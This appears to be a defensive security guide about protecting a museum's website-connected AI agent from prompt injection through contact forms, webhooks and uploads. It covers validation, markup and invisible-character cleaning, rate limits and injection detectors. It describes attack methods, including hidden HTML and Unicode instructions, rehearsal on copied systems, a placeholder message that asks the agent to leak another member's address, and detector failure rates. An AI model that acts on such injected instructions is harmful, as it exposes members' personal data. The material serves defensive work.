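Drupal's JSON:API module makes a site's content available to other programs. Drupal's *Security considerations* says the module is read-only by default, so even logged-in users cannot write through it. However, the read-only mode was added in version 2.4 of the module, and according to Drupal, it was set to off on sites that already had the module. An administrator can check the setting at `/admin/config/services/jsonapi`.

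With read-only mode off, the module applies only Drupal's ordinary permissions, so an anonymous visitor still needs permission to create that type of content. Validation may be weaker, though, because Drupal originally put its checks in the code that handles forms, and contributed modules may still do so. API requests skip those checks. A site that needs to accept one type of content through the API can remove the POST and PATCH routes for all the others, and Drupal provides sample code for this. Drupal also suggests moving the API to a secret path to frustrate automated attacks, but if a public page calls the API, the path is visible in that page's code.

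Strapi assigns every request without a login to a role called Public, which starts with no permissions on any content type the site owner creates. Strapi advises against ever giving this role permission to create, update or delete, because anyone on the internet can use it. A contact form has to create submissions, so the museum could follow this advice by having its own web server receive the form, check it, and write to Strapi with a token that can only create submissions. This takes extra code, but it stops strangers from skipping the checks by sending requests directly to the CMS.

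If a site owner opens Strapi to public writing, a stranger's POST request publishes the new entry immediately unless the request specifies draft status. If the museum wants to review each entry before publication, its server has to set that status itself rather than rely on the sender.

Strapi's *Users & Permissions REST API* describes most authentication endpoints as public by default. A new user gets the Authenticated role, so if the museum leaves registration open and allows that role to post reviews, anyone can also post one by creating an account. Registration accepts only a username, an email address and a password unless the developer lists more fields, so a stranger can add little text at that stage.

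Payload requires a login for every operation by default, according to Payload's *Access Control*, which gives a contact form as an example of when to change this rule. The form plug-in changes it for its own records. Its npm page explains that anyone should be able to create a submission, but reading and updating submissions require permission. Installing the plug-in therefore adds a public endpoint at `/api/form-submissions`. File uploads are off by default. Once the developer turns them on, an upload field accepts files of any type and size unless someone sets limits for that field.

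### Choosing who can post

For each row of the inventory, the museum can remove the route, require a login, require a verified email address, or leave the route open with limits. Before choosing, it should check whether the agent needs the record. The membership assistant doesn't need comments, for example, so the museum can stop it from reading them and still let visitors post them. Permissions on the agent's side are a separate subject.

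Removing a route gives the most certain protection, and the museum would lose little by removing the one for link notifications. The museum can also remove the event sign-up mutation if the website's form no longer uses it. Removal has to happen on the server, because deleting a form from a page leaves its endpoint running, and anyone who kept the address can still post to it. Old campaign forms are worth looking for because nobody needs them and they may still write to the same table.

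A login requirement suits the shop reviews. The museum could accept reviews only from accounts that have bought something, so each new account would require a purchase, if only at the price of a postcard, and staff would have an account to block. A login requirement would be a bad choice for the contact form, because people use it to ask how to join or to say that they can't log in. Requiring a login also doesn't make the text safe, because a paying member or someone who has stolen a member's password can write anything in a message.

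To verify an email address, the site sends a link to it and holds the submission until someone clicks. The click proves that the sender can read mail at that address, so the museum's staff know that a draft reply will go to the person who wrote in. However, the museum loses messages from genuine senders who never click. If one in ten didn't, it would lose up to 1,000 of its 10,000 submissions a month. The check mostly deters people who send in bulk, because an attacker can open a free mailbox in minutes.

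Email verification works only if the site stores the unverified message where no agent can read it and leaves the message out of the confirmation email. Marking the message "pending" in the same table doesn't help if the agent's tool also returns pending records. If the confirmation email repeated the message, a stranger could enter someone else's address and have the museum send that person the text. Verification seems reasonable for the school-visit form because teachers have work addresses and expect some paperwork, and because the form accepts files.

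The contact form and the error-report key both stay open, with limits. Every visitor's browser needs the key, so the museum has to protect itself against misuse of it mainly by restricting the coding agent.

### Signed webhooks

The ticket seller's webhook has only one legitimate sender, so the museum can require proof of who sent each message. The usual method is a signature based on a secret that the ticket seller and the museum share. A signed request might look like this:

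```
POST /hooks/tickets HTTP/1.1
Host: museum.example
Content-Type: application/json
X-Timestamp: 1791367200
X-Signature: 5f2c...e91a

{"order": "T-20611", "tickets": 2,
 "note": "We arrive by wheelchair taxi at ten."}
```

The ticket seller calculates the signature with HMAC-SHA256, a function that takes the secret and the message and produces a 256-bit number. Without the secret, nobody can feasibly calculate the right number, and changing a single character of the message produces a different one. The museum's server repeats the calculation and compares the results:

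```
signed = timestamp + b"." + raw_body
expected = hmac.new(secret, signed, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()

if not hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature):
    reject()
if abs(time.time() - int(timestamp)) > 300:
    reject()
```

The server has to check the signature against the body exactly as it arrived. If it parses the JSON and writes it out again, even a changed space will make a genuine signature fail. `compare_digest` takes the same time wherever the first difference occurs, so an attacker can't work out the signature piece by piece from response times. The last check rejects messages more than five minutes old, which stops an attacker from resending a captured request after that. To stop repeats within the five minutes, the server can also store the order numbers it has received.

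A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the secret and that nobody has changed it since, but not who wrote the note. A stranger typed the note when buying two tickets, and the ticket seller's server signed it along with the rest of the order. The museum can therefore rely on the order number and the number of tickets as the ticket seller's data, but it should treat the note exactly like a message from the contact form. Developers easily get this wrong because the check passes or fails for the whole request, and the code after it tends to treat everything in the request as trusted.

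The same method can't protect the contact form. The visitor's browser would need the secret to sign the request, and anyone could then copy it from the page.

### What CSRF tokens, CORS, CAPTCHAs and honeypots stop

Most sites already have some protection on their forms, but the common measures are meant for hostile websites or bulk spam, not for a stranger who deliberately sends one message.

A cross-site request forgery (CSRF) token doesn't stop an attacker from posting on the contact form, because anyone who loads the form gets a valid token to send back. The token is a random value that the server places in its own form and expects back. It is the usual defence against CSRF, in which someone logged in to the site visits a hostile page that makes their browser send the site a request, possibly with their login cookie attached. The hostile page can't read the token, so its request fails.

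CSRF tokens still matter for forms that staff use. Without one, a malicious web page could make a curator's browser save a note under the curator's name. The note would look like internal text, and the museum might give an agent more freedom to act on it than on a message from a stranger.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server specify which other websites' scripts may read its responses in a browser. Only browsers enforce these rules, so CORS can't keep a stranger's script away from a public endpoint if the script runs outside a browser. For the same reason, Strapi suggests testing with `curl`, a command-line program for sending requests, when an API call fails in the browser. If the call works in `curl`, the cause is CORS and not a missing permission.

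Even in a browser, CORS doesn't block every cross-site request. Any website can include an HTML form that posts to the museum's server, and the browser will send it regardless of the CORS rules, which only stop the other site's script from reading the reply. When a script on another site tries to send JSON, the browser first asks the server for permission and doesn't send the request without it. An endpoint that accepts only JSON is therefore partly protected against hostile pages, but not against `curl`.

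A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It deters spammers if the server checks the answer instead of leaving that to the page, because a spammer who earns a fraction of a penny per message can't afford to pay a person to solve each puzzle. But an attacker who wants the museum's member list can solve one by hand. A CAPTCHA also shuts out some genuine visitors, particularly those with impaired vision, which should matter to a public museum.

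A honeypot is a form field that people can't see. Simple bots fill in every field they find, so the server can discard any submission that has a value in this one. The field doesn't affect visitors as long as screen readers and browser autofill skip it. An attacker who has looked at the form once will leave it empty. The museum should also check what happens to the submissions the honeypot catches, because some plug-ins keep them in a spam folder, which an agent that lists all entries may read.

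These measures are still worth having, because with less junk in the table, staff have a better chance of noticing an odd message and the agent costs less to run. But less spam doesn't mean a lower risk of injection, since an attacker may need only one accepted message.

### Rate limits and repeated attempts

A rate limit restricts how many requests one sender can make in a given time. It doesn't check the text, so its value against injection depends on how many attempts an attacker needs.

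Suppose each hostile message makes the agent do what the attacker wants with probability p. One message fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n messages all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 10%), the probability that 22 attempts all fail is 0.9^22, or about 0.098, so the attacker has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If the museum allows three posts a day from each network address, 22 attempts take eight days from one address but only one day from eight addresses, which together allow 24 posts a day.

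| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance | Days from one address | Days from eight addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| 1% | 230 | 77 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 768 | 96 |

A rate limit is therefore most useful when other defences have already made each attempt unlikely to work. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, the limit barely delays an attacker with several addresses. At a 0.1% chance, even an attacker with eight addresses needs more than three months, and staff have a fair chance of noticing 24 strange messages a day among the museum's 330 or so.

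A rate limit designed for one purpose can be far too generous for another. Strapi's login endpoint allows five requests every five minutes by default, which is sensible against password guessing because an attacker may need thousands of tries. On a contact form, the same limit would allow 22 messages in about 20 minutes.

The limit also depends on what counts as one sender. A home connection using IPv6, the newer addressing system, often has 2^64 addresses, so the server should count the whole block as one sender. A school or mobile network may put hundreds of people behind a single address, and a limit of three a day could lock out a class writing to the museum after a visit. If the site is behind a proxy, the server must take the sender's address from its own proxy, not from a header the sender can fill in.

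GraphQL needs a separate server-side check that counts records, because a single request can contain many mutations. If the museum counts only requests, an attacker could create 50 records using just one of the three requests allowed that day.

A cap on the form's total submissions would also limit an attacker who uses multiple addresses, but the attacker could fill the quota every morning and close the form to everyone else. The museum could instead keep accepting messages above the cap and store them where the agent can't read them until an employee has reviewed them.

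The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. Suppose a text always works on one agent in ten and never on the others. Its success rate across all agents is 10%, but sending it 22 times to the same agent still gives only a 10% chance of success, not the 90% the formula gives. Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, since they can change the text after each failure, and p may rise as they learn. The agent may also read several of the messages in one run, so that their effects combine. The table is best used to compare limits, since it can't predict how long a particular site will last before an attack succeeds.

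Rehearsal is a more serious problem for rate limits. WordPress and many of its plug-ins are free to download, and anyone can pay to use the same language model. An attacker can build a copy of the museum's system and test thousands of messages on it without meeting a rate limit or appearing in the museum's logs. PromptArmor did much the same when it attacked a sales assistant it had assembled itself. The copy won't be exact, because the attacker has to guess the museum's standing instructions, its tools and any filter it runs, so a message that works on the copy may fail on the real site. But if rehearsal raises the chance of success per message from 10% to 90%, the first message is as likely to succeed as at least one of the 22 unrehearsed messages would have been, and a limit of three a day won't stop it.

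## Validating fields and cleaning markup

Validation means checking that each field has the form the site expects before accepting the submission. Cleaning means changing the accepted text before storing it, for example by removing HTML. On a site connected to an agent, validation and cleaning are meant to leave strangers few fields in which they can write a sentence, and to make sure the agent reads the same text as the staff.

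Mozilla's *Input validation* recommends checks in the browser because they show visitors their mistakes immediately. The server must repeat all of these checks, since an attacker can send the HTTP request without loading the page. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist for developers, also calls for all validation to run on a trusted system, which excludes a visitor's browser.

### The order of the steps

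For the contact form, the museum's server could work in this order:

1. Check that the content type is `application/json` and that the body is no larger than 32 KB.
2. Decode the body as UTF-8 and parse it once, rejecting invalid characters and repeated field names.
3. Reject the request if it contains a field that the form doesn't have.
4. Check each field's type, length and allowed values.
5. Normalise the Unicode text and remove invisible characters that have no use in a contact form.
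6. Reduce any markup to plain text.
7. Repeat the checks in step 4 on the cleaned text.
8. Build the record from the checked fields and store it.

The size check comes before parsing because a parser must process the whole body, and a few very large requests could keep the server too busy to handle others. The 32 KB limit leaves room for escaped characters. A message of 2,000 English characters takes about 2 KB, but JSON lets a sender write any character as an escape code of up to 12 bytes, so a valid message could take 24 KB.

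Those codes are also why the server has to parse the body before it examines the text. A program that searches the raw body for a word will miss it if the sender wrote its letters as codes. A body can also contain two fields called `message`. Most parsers keep the last and some keep the first, so the validation code could approve one message while the CMS stores the other. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests making parsing a separate layer between raw input and internal data. Here, that means the server parses the body once and passes only the result to the CMS.

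Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same text to a single one. The letter é, for example, can be one character or an e followed by a combining accent. The coding rules of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* both require normalisation before validation, because normalising afterwards can change characters that the server has already checked. Step 7 meets this requirement. Step 4 is still useful because it rejects plainly wrong requests with little computation.

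According to SEI, NFKC is often the most suitable form of normalisation for validating text in arbitrary encodings. But NFKC replaces some characters with simpler ones, so "20 m²" becomes "20 m2". The museum could store messages in NFC, a milder form that leaves the text looking the same, and give an NFKC copy to any program that searches them. If it stores NFKC, it has to remove markup after normalising, because NFKC turns the wide angle brackets used in Chinese and Japanese typing into ordinary ones, which can open an HTML tag.

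Storage comes last because an agent might read the record as soon as it exists. A nightly cleaning job would leave new records uncleaned for up to a day.

### A schema for the contact form

JSON Schema is a standard way to describe the data a program accepts, and Mozilla suggests it for input that arrives as JSON. This schema covers steps 3 and 4:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
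  "required": ["name", "email", "topic", "message"],
  "properties": {
    "name": {
      "type": "string",
      "minLength": 1,
      "maxLength": 80,
      "pattern": "^[^<>\\r\\n]+$"
    },
    "email": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 254,
      "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9._%+'-]{1,64}@[A-Za-z0-9-]+(\\.[A-Za-z0-9-]+)+$"
    },
    "membership_no": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^([0-9]{5})?$"
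    },
    "topic": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["opening-hours", "renewal", "lost-property",
               "school-visit", "other"]
    },
    "message": {
      "type": "string",
      "minLength": 1,
      "maxLength": 2000
    }
  }
}
```

`"additionalProperties": false` matters most, because JSON Schema otherwise accepts any extra field. If the form also sends a CAPTCHA answer or a honeypot field, the server has to check and remove that field before applying the schema, or validation will reject every submission.

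A pattern describes the characters a value can contain. The symbols `^` and `$` anchor it to the start and end of the value. Without them, a pattern for five digits would accept any text that contains five digits, even a whole paragraph. Mozilla warns that patterns are hard to get right and that an attacker can stall the server by exploiting a badly written one that takes too long to evaluate. A maintained validation library is usually safer for more complicated checks.

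The museum's email pattern is deliberately narrower than the internet standards. GitHub (2022) notes that the standards allow an address whose first part is a space in quotation marks, and that an attacker can use this flexibility to put hostile text in an address. The museum's pattern rejects such addresses. It also rejects a few real ones, such as those with accented letters before the @, and their owners would have to use another address or telephone instead.

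Strict validation would do more harm in name fields. CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail* uses the surname O'Reilly to show that a valid value can contain a character dangerous in an SQL command. A parameterised query handles the apostrophe safely, so the museum can store the visitor's name unchanged. A pattern limited to English letters would also reject Nguyễn and any name written in Arabic.

### Three submissions

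An ordinary visitor sends this:

```json
{"name": "M. O'Reilly",
 "email": "m.oreilly@mail.example",
 "membership_no": "",
 "topic": "lost-property",
 "message": "I left a green umbrella in the café on Sunday."}
```

It passes every check, and cleaning changes nothing.

Now suppose that the museum's records also have a `review_status` field, and that the agent's tool returns only records marked "approved". A second sender adds that field to an otherwise ordinary request:

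```json
{"name": "J. Smith",
 "email": "j.smith@mail.example",
 "topic": "other",
 "message": "When does the café close?",
 "review_status": "approved"}
```

The server rejects this at step 3. Without that step, the result would depend on how the CMS saves the request. Many frameworks can copy every field of a request into the database field of the same name. If the developer hasn't restricted which fields the framework copies, a sender can set values that the form never offered, a weakness known as mass assignment.

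OWASP's *C5* (2018) gives the example of a user who adds `privilege=admin` to a profile update request. Adobe's *Mass assignment* describes a less obvious case, in which the code identifies the logged-in user and then copies the request's fields over that user's data. If the sender has added another user's `id` to those fields, the update changes that other user's record.

An attacker needs the field's name, which is rarely secret. *Mass assignment*, an entry in a guide to API risks, notes that attackers can guess field names from the data an API returns to GET requests. With an open-source CMS, they can read the names in the code.

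Current systems still have this fault. One example is CVE-2026-8327, disclosed in May 2026 and listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Concrete CMS, an open-source system, passed all of a profile form's POST data to the function that updates a user, so a request could change the account's password without giving the current one, or turn off a check meant to detect hijacked sessions.

OWASP recommends either a separate object that contains only the expected input or a list of the fields that the framework may copy. A list of forbidden fields is weaker, because it becomes incomplete as soon as a plug-in adds a new one. GCVE's *Improperly Controlled Modification of Dynamically-Determined Object Attributes*, the catalogue entry for mass assignment, also prefers lists of permitted fields. At step 8, the museum's code can name each field itself and supply the internal values:

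```python
record = {
    "name": clean["name"],
    "email": clean["email"],
    "membership_no": clean.get("membership_no", ""),
    "topic": clean["topic"],
    "message": clean["message"],
    "review_status": "pending",
    "source": "contact-form",
}
```

This code would protect the review status even if somebody later removed `additionalProperties` from the schema. It would also stop a sender from changing `source` to make a message appear to come from a curator.

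The server could silently drop the extra field and accept the rest of the request, or it could reject the whole request. The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input* allows either, while OWASP's checklist says every validation failure should lead to rejection. Rejection suits the museum better. Its own form never sends a `review_status`, so a request that contains one probably came from somebody probing the endpoint, and a rejected request is easier to find in the log.

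The third submission has no extra fields:

```json
{"name": "A. Jones",
 "email": "a.jones@mail.example",
 "topic": "renewal",
 "message": "How do I renew my card? [A sentence telling the agent to put another member's address in the reply.]"}
```

The words in brackets stand for the hostile sentence. This submission passes because every field has the right type and length, the topic is on the list, and the message contains no markup or invisible characters for the cleaning steps to remove.

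No reasonable change to the schema would fix this. Visitors often put instructions in contact forms, such as "cancel my renewal" or "send the tickets to my new address", so a rule against commands would reject the people the form is for. A member asking for their own details and a stranger asking for the same details can use identical wording. The requests differ only in what the sender is entitled to know, and the schema has no information about that.

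Security guidance offers little help with free text. ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free form Unicode text in Python* calls OWASP's advice on it "rather vague and rather discouraging", though it's hard to see what more definite advice OWASP could give. In its checklist, OWASP says developers should add further controls if they have to accept potentially hazardous input, as they clearly do with a message field connected to an agent.

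### How much room each field leaves

Validation can still reduce the number of places where a stranger can write an instruction. At roughly six characters per English word, including the space, the schema leaves this much room:

| Field | Rule | Room for a stranger's words |
|---|---|---|
| `topic` | One of five values | None |
| `membership_no` | Empty or five digits | None |
| `email` | Restricted characters, up to 254 | About 42 words, joined by dots or hyphens |
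| `name` | Up to 80 characters, no line breaks | About 13 words |
| `message` | Up to 2,000 characters | About 330 words |

A list of allowed values is the most reliable check. The sender can choose "renewal" or "other" but can't add a sentence to either. Mozilla treats a value that was never in the form's list as a strong sign of an attack, since nobody can select it on the page. The museum should log any value outside the current list, but a single one doesn't prove an attack, because a visitor might have opened the form before the museum renamed a topic and submitted it afterwards.

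The same approach works elsewhere on the site. The school-visit form can ask for the date, number of pupils and age group instead of a description of the visit. Members could choose their access needs from a list, with a free-text box only for needs the list doesn't cover. The agent would then rarely read outside text in a member's record.

A length limit blocks long payloads, including any that rely on pages of invented conversation or background. The museum's limit of 2,000 characters is less than a twentieth of the 42,000 that Salesforce's lead form accepted. But a short instruction still fits in the message, and can even fit in the name or email field. Those two fields need particular attention because a tool that lists submissions often returns them without the message, and an employee might not realize that an agent could follow instructions in a name or email address.

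A character limit can also be too low. Someone complaining about an accident on the stairs may need more than 2,000 characters, so the page should list a postal address or telephone number.

These rules protect only the routes that use them. OWASP recommends one central validation library for the whole application, so in a CMS the public form, the API, any import tool and any plug-in that inserts entries directly should all call the same code.

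### Reducing HTML and Markdown to plain text

Markup is text that controls how a page looks, such as an HTML tag for bold type. It can make the message a person sees differ from the one a model receives. If the screen where staff read submissions renders HTML, an employee might see only one line about a lost umbrella while the model also receives a hidden paragraph.

Attackers already hide text this way on public web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google and Forcepoint found instructions shrunk to a single pixel, made almost transparent, or placed in HTML comments or page metadata. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, lists 22 techniques that attackers have used to build such payloads on live sites.

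A contact form doesn't need markup, so the server can reduce each message to plain text. It removes HTML comments, scripts, style rules, images and the attributes inside tags, and keeps the words between the tags, including any text that the sender had styled to be invisible. The message may still contain an instruction to the model, but with the styling gone, an employee who opens it can read everything the model reads.

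The server needs an HTML parser to clean markup. When a simple pattern deletes a tag, the text on either side can join to form a new one, so Okta, a login software company, advises repeating such deletions until the text stops changing. OWASP recommends a library that parses and cleans HTML.

Repeating steps 5 and 6 is useful even with a parser, because HTML can represent a bracket or an invisible character by a code, which the parser turns back into the character. The museum can run both steps until the text stops changing and reject a message that is still changing after, say, five rounds. A visitor who asks the web team a question about HTML might lose part of their example, but that is acceptable for a museum.

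Markdown, a simpler notation for formatted text, needs the same treatment. It can include links and images, and many chat applications display it automatically. In *Sanitization and Sandboxing*, part of version 4.0.3 of its security verification standard, OWASP asks developers to sanitise, disable or isolate user-supplied Markdown. The museum can delete images and replace each link with its visible words and a note that the server removed an address. It should also remove web addresses from the running text if the agent has a tool that opens pages. It could keep the addresses of pages on its own site, because visitors use them to report broken pages.

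If comments need formatting for public display, the site can keep a cleaned HTML version for the page and give the agent a separate plain-text version. An ordinary HTML sanitiser is designed mainly to stop scripts and may keep image descriptions and screen-reader labels, which visitors don't normally see.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how much cleaning helps. They hid instructions in 6,200 pages written in the style of social media, then had language models answer questions using passages from those pages. The table shows how often the models followed the hidden instructions.

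| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaned | Unicode normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden section of text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image description | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Screen-reader label | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

HTML cleaning and Unicode normalisation each worked almost only on the hiding places they were meant for, and neither did much against text hidden in screen-reader labels. HTML cleaning added 31 milliseconds to a median query of about one second, and Unicode normalisation added 5.

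The percentages won't carry over to the museum because Guo and Wei tested open models from 2024 and earlier that only answered questions, whereas the museum's agent also calls tools. Removing a hidden instruction helps with any model, though, because a model can't follow text it never receives. Of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences, 49% used commands in the visible body text. Those attacks resemble the museum's third submission, and cleaning the markup won't remove them.

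### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters are normally invisible. Some of these control how neighbouring letters join or which direction text runs, and others are left over from abandoned uses. A sender can encode a message in them, and an employee who looks at the text will see only the ordinary words around it.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow instructions hidden this way in trivia questions. Without tools or hints, the models followed them in at most 1.1% of cases. When the models could run Python code but still had no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. When they could run code and their standing instructions also explained that hidden text was present, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

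A stranger using a contact form can't edit the museum's standing instructions, so the lower rates apply. The risk is probably small for an agent like the museum's, which can't run code. But the results come from older models, and newer ones may be better at decoding hidden text. Removing the characters takes almost no work, so there is little reason to accept even a small risk.

Removing invisible characters can damage legitimate text. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, deletes every character from U+200B to U+200D, along with several others. That range includes the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D). Persian uses the non-joiner to separate parts of a word, and without it the letters run together in the wrong shapes. Several Indic scripts need one or both characters to form the right letter combinations. The joiner also combines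 emoji of people into a single family emoji. For this reason, Graves warns against removing all zero-width characters, although he recommends removing the whole block of tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F). That would leave most national flag emoji intact but turn those of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, because each consists of a black flag followed by tag characters.

A better rule starts from Unicode's own list of "default-ignorable" characters, which are those that normally display as nothing. The server removes everything on the list, along with control characters other than tabs and line breaks, but makes four exceptions:

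| Characters | Who needs them | When the server keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners (U+200C, U+200D) | Writers of Persian and Indic scripts; anyone using combined emoji | One at a time, directly after a letter or mark of a script that uses them, or after an emoji |
| Direction marks (U+200E, U+200F) | Writers who mix Arabic or Hebrew with other scripts | One at a time, in a message with right-to-left letters |
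| Variation selectors | Anyone using emoji; people whose names contain rare forms of Chinese characters | One at a time, directly after a visible character |
| Tag characters | Anyone using the flags of England, Scotland or Wales | Only as part of the exact sequence for one of these three flags |

The rule still leaves some room for hidden data, especially in Persian or Hindi messages, but very little in English ones. Neither the rule nor normalisation deals with letters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". These letters are a problem for programs that search for particular words, although an employee would still read the sentence correctly.

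The server should remove stray invisible characters without rejecting the message, because honest visitors send them by accident. For example, a telephone number copied from a contacts app can include two invisible direction controls. The server should still record how many characters it removes. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the normalised version, logging what has changed and raising an alert on the differences. An alert for every stray character would annoy the staff, so the museum needs a threshold. A hidden instruction of 12 letters and spaces took 12 invisible characters in one of Graves's two encodings and 96 in the other. The server could hold a message for an employee to review if it removes ten or more invisible characters. That threshold is a judgement and may need adjusting once the museum has seen real messages.

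The museum's 360,000 old submissions have not been through this process. The museum can run the same cleaning code on them before letting the agent read any, and keep the originals where no agent can reach them in case somebody needs to investigate a message later.

### Uploaded files

Mozilla's first recommendation for uploads, such as those on the school-visit form, is to accept files only from logged-in users. If the museum doesn't want teachers to create accounts, it could ask for the file after an employee has answered the first message, or drop the upload field.

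If the field stays, the server should generate a new name for each file, because an agent may read the name the sender chose. The server should also limit file size, accept only the file types the museum needs, and store the files on a separate host or outside the website's public folders. It can check the type by the file's extension, as Mozilla suggests, but it should also check that the contents match, because a sender can rename any file.

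Photographs often include a title and caption in their metadata, and WordPress can copy both into the media library, where they look like text an employee wrote. Saving the image again without its metadata removes them. SVG images are text files that can contain scripts, titles and descriptions, so the simplest choice is to refuse them. PDF files can contain text that doesn't show on the page, but the enquiry agent can't read attached files, and there is no good reason to change that.

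## Screening submissions with a prompt-injection detector

The museum's third submission passed every check because its only fault is the meaning of one sentence. A detector is a program or model that judges whether a text contains a prompt injection, so it is the first control that could catch that sentence. Most detectors score each text, and the site flags any text whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The catch rate is the share of hostile texts flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

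### Keyword rules

A keyword rule matches a phrase or pattern, such as wording that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Checking a message against a list of rules takes well under a millisecond and costs almost nothing, but each rule covers only the language it was written in.

The consultancy Grey Ridge Signals runs rules like these on its own contact form before a language model sorts the messages. In *How we built a prompt-injection-hardened AI receptionist* (2026), the firm says the rules catch lazy attacks and will miss disguised ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that their keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in an English test set. The rules flagged none of that set's harmless texts, but they flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless texts about security, AI instructions and similar subjects. A longer list of rules would catch more attacks, but it would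 probably also flag more harmless messages that mention these subjects.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on examples to tell hostile text from harmless text. Meta offers a free one, Prompt Guard 2, in two sizes. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19. In Meta's private test, the larger version caught 97.5% of English attacks and the smaller one caught 88.7%, both at a 1% false positive rate. Meta evaluated both in eight languages but recommends the smaller one mainly for English.

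Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to label a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. The museum's third submission contains a request for another member's address, which doesn't need to mention earlier instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could pass it while working as Meta intended.

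Google Cloud and Microsoft run detectors on their own servers. Google's Model Armor lets customers choose among three confidence levels, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Model Armor doesn't decode Base64 or similar encodings, so the museum should hold any message with a long encoded string for a person to read. Microsoft's Prompt Shields reports only whether it detected an attack. Microsoft distinguishes attacks by the agent's user from attacks hidden in documents, and the museum should submit form messages as documents because the agent's user is the employee.

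Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list nine tested languages, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists eight. Neither list includes Arabic or Polish, though both companies say their detectors can work in other languages with varying quality.

The fees are small at the museum's volume. *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, from the documentation for the language-model gateway LiteLLM, says Azure bills one unit for each started 1,000 characters and gives a sample price of 0.38 (presumably dollars) per 1,000 units. At that price, 10,000 messages a month of up to 2,000 characters each would cost at most about $8.

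### Language models as judges

A site can also use a general language model as a detector by giving it the text and a question. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two models the user's request and the text an agent's tool had returned, then asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" compared with "No" as the first word of the answer.

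A judge can apply the site's own criteria. The museum could tell it to flag any message that asks for somebody else's details, which a ready-made classifier has no basis for flagging. But the judge also has to read the hostile text, which may mislead it. Its results also depend heavily on the question it is given. Liu's question asked mainly about actions, and one of Liu's judges caught 61–69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that altered how the assistant answered.

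Judges cost more than small classifiers because the models are much larger. If each message and its instructions total 1,000 tokens, the museum would process ten million tokens a month. Judges usually cover many languages because they run on general models, but the museum would still have to test that coverage.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes Agent Builder's guardrails as "not foolproof" but an effective first wave of protection. PromptArmor, for example, got a form entry past one.

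### Filters that rewrite the text

A rewriting filter removes the suspected instruction and passes on the rest of the message. DataFilter is a model trained to do this. Most defences are less precise. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and found only six that worked on individual words or segments.

Removing instructions from submitted text works well for web pages and reports, where instructions to the reader are often out of place. It works poorly for the museum's contact form because most of the messages are requests. If the filter deletes "please cancel my renewal" from a longer message, the agent answers only what remains, and nobody sees a flag. A site that uses such a filter should keep the original message and log every deletion. Model Armor and Prompt Shields report or block the text, but do not remove injected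 instructions from it.

| Kind | Time per message | Main cost | Languages | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Under a millisecond | Upkeep of the list | Those of the rules | Misses reworded attacks; flags people discussing security |
| Small classifier | About 20–90 ms for Prompt Guard 2 | A server or a small fee | Often eight or nine tested | Misses attacks unlike its training data; flags instruction-like text |
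| Language model as judge | Often a second or more | A model call per message | Broad but uneven | Misses what the question leaves out; can itself be misled |
| Rewriting filter | Similar to a judge, or longer if it writes out the whole text | A model call per message | Depends on the model | Deletes honest requests without anyone noticing |

### How far test scores carry over

Liu ran fifteen detectors and the two judges on three public collections of attacks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows how many attacks some of these systems caught at a 1% false positive rate.

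| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, so its high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that it would suit a site that receives emails and messages. On AgentDojo, it missed nearly every attack at the same false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2's results are well below the 97.5% in Meta's own test, which measured attacks typed directly to a model.

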